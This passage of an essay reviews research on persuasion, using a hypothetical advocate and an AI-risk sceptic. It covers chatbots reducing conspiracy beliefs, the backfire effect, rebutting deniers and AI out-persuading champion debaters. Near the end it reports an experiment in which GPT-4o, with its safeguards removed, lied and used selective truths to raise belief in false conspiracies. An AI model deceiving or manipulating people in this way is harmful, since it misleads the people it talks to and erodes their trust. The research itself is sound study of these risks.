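Ballot and colleagues told some people that the chatbot they were arguing with was a human. These people's confidence fell by nearly 14 points more than the control group's, compared with 8 points more for people who knew they were arguing with an AI, although the chatbot and its instructions were the same. People saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain the difference. In a similar experiment that was not specifically about health, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found no meaningful difference between telling people they were talking to a human and telling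 them it was an AI.

Other evidence suggests that distrust matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people rated an AI as less persuasive after being given reason to think it was politically biased. But people who distrusted AI could still be persuaded. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, the researchers' statistical model predicted that belief in the conspiracy would typically drop by about 10 points even among people with minimal trust in AI.

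Tom doubts that researchers are competent, and he also thinks they profit from alarming him. These experiments hardly tested that second suspicion.

### The backfire effect

Nyhan, who reproduced the chatbot result, is better known for a 2010 study with Jason Reifler. They reported that some conservatives who were told that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found. They called this a backfire effect, and it became a popular reason not to correct people's false beliefs. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* notes that the early work used only 130 college students, in 2005 and 2006, when the war was constantly in the news.

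In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2018) found no consistent sign of the backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,000 people and 52 political issues. While the work was under way, they told Poynter (2016) that people across the political spectrum mostly moved at least part of the way towards the facts. People were especially happy to accept a correction that embarrassed the other side.

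So Ruth needn't fear that an accurate fact will usually make Tom more stubborn, though it may not move him very far. Chan and Albarracín combined the results of 75 studies on scientific misinformation and concluded that attempts to debunk it were on average unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success.

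*Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2026) explains that the original researchers compared the effect of a correction with the influence the misinformation still had afterwards. For example, people who never heard a false claim might rate their belief in it at 30 out of 100, people who heard it at 50, and people who heard it and then a correction at 40. The correction removed 10 points of error and left 10, so it scores roughly zero. Somebody who wanted the error gone would call that a failure, even though the correction removed half of it.

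### How rare complete refusal is

These averages can't show that hardly anyone rejects all evidence. If the average fall in a group of 100 people is 12 points, everyone may have moved by 12, or 30 people may have moved by 40 while the other 70 didn't move at all.

Comparing groups gives somewhat better evidence. In the 2024 experiments, people who said their theory was extremely important to their worldview still lowered their confidence by about 6 points more than similar people in the control group. The researchers also used a statistical model to look for kinds of people the conversation didn't affect, but the model predicted a drop in confidence for every kind. Conspiracy believers as a class are therefore probably not closed to evidence, though many people had assumed they were. Every group could still include a stubborn minority.

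A person who is unmoved after eight minutes with a chatbot isn't necessarily a dogmatic sceptic, because they have seen only a small part of the possible evidence. But these studies, like the forecasting one, probably attracted few people who refuse all discussion.

The rating scale also makes it harder to apply these results to Tom. Someone who goes from 55 to about 69 on a 100-point scale has multiplied their odds by about 1.8. If Tom multiplied his by the same amount, he would go from 1 per cent to 1.8 per cent. He would have responded to the argument as much as the other person did, but he and Ruth might both think his view hadn't changed.

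### Answering a denier in front of an audience

Even if nothing would change Tom's mind, Ruth may have to decide whether to answer him in public. The World Health Organization tells officials who face a vaccine denier to speak to the audience. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments that tested how well different answers work. Participants heard or read a discussion, presented as a radio show, in which somebody argued against vaccination or, in one experiment, against climate science.

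When nobody answered the denier, people became less favourable to vaccination and the other behaviours that science supports, and less willing to adopt them. Answering the denier reduced this effect. An advocate could correct the facts or expose the denier's technique, such as demanding that a vaccine be perfectly safe when no medicine is. Both methods helped, and the researchers found no evidence that combining them worked better than using one. They also did not find that answering backfired, even among groups they thought vulnerable to this, such as American conservatives.

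Ruth should therefore answer Tom at the hearing, with whichever sort of answer she has time for. But the evidence for vaccination is overwhelming, so an advocate who exposed a denier's technique also led people towards the truth. With AI risk, exposing a bad technique shows only that one argument is bad. Tom could win over the audience in the same way by pointing out that Ruth had chosen her most frightening examples, even though the risk would be no smaller.

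Organisers of public debates sometimes measure persuasion by polling the audience before and after, and declare the side with the larger gain the winner. These votes are hard to interpret. Suppose 600 people in an audience of 1,000 arrive thinking that AI threatens humanity, and one in ten people on each side changes their mind. The majority loses 60 supporters and gains 40, so the other side wins even though its arguments were no more persuasive. The debates also lack a control group, so nobody knows how the vote would have gone with different speakers.

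### What warnings about AI do to an audience

Swoboda and colleagues couldn't directly test whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, but an experiment can test this, at least for individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to stories about existential risk from AI, those people became more concerned about catastrophic risks and no less concerned about current harms.

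This counts against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction uses it up. It doesn't settle whether funders, newspapers or regulators get distracted. A foundation with $10 million to give, for example, has less left for other causes whenever it funds one.

The result also shows that a warning can raise concern about AI fairly easily. This is consistent with the sceptical forecasters barely changing their estimates in eight weeks, because people can worry more about something without thinking it more likely. A film about a plane crash, for example, can make you more worried about crashes without making you think they are any more common. Ruth should be careful about counting such worry as a success, because a frightening story could produce it even if the story were false.

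### Champion debaters against an AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. In four experiments with 6,923 people, each persuader messaged someone to try to change their mind or get them to give money. The debaters chose which British policy questions to argue about, had weeks to prepare, and could win up to £1,000.

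The human persuaders were still less persuasive than the AI. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something neutral, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader. In the last experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

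The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had had extra coaching. This fits the finding that facts accounted for most of the persuasion in the conspiracy experiments. Persuasion through facts is less reassuring than it sounds, because few people will check every claim in half a dozen replies of nearly 300 words each.

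### Persuading without justifying

Ruth persuades Tom when she changes what he believes. She justifies the claim to him when she gives him good reasons for it, and she could do either without the other. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) show how much the two can differ in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

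In the first of four experiments, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to lie. Its arguments against a theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, while its arguments for one raised belief by 13.6, and the difference in size was not significant. People rated the arguments for the theories as stronger, although about a quarter of the checkable claims in them were false.

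If Tom talked to an AI like this and came away a little more worried about AI risk, he would have learned almost nothing about the risk. Scott Alexander ignores clever arguments for this reason, and the measurements support him. Very large changes of mind were slightly more informative. Sixteen per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against a theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued for one. If Tom had been in the experiment and moved that far, there would have been about a 70 per cent chance that he had heard the case against the theory.

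When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, its case against the theories worked about as well as before, but its case for them became much less persuasive. The case for them still raised belief by 4.6 points, even though fewer than 6 per cent of its claims were plainly false, since true statements can mislead people when others are left out.

Ruth could ask an AI to persuade Tom, and it would probably do better than she has. If she let it invent experiments, he might come to believe something true for worthless reasons, and he might also find out that the experiments were invented. When the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and corrected its false claims, belief in the theories dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it was before anyone tried to persuade them.
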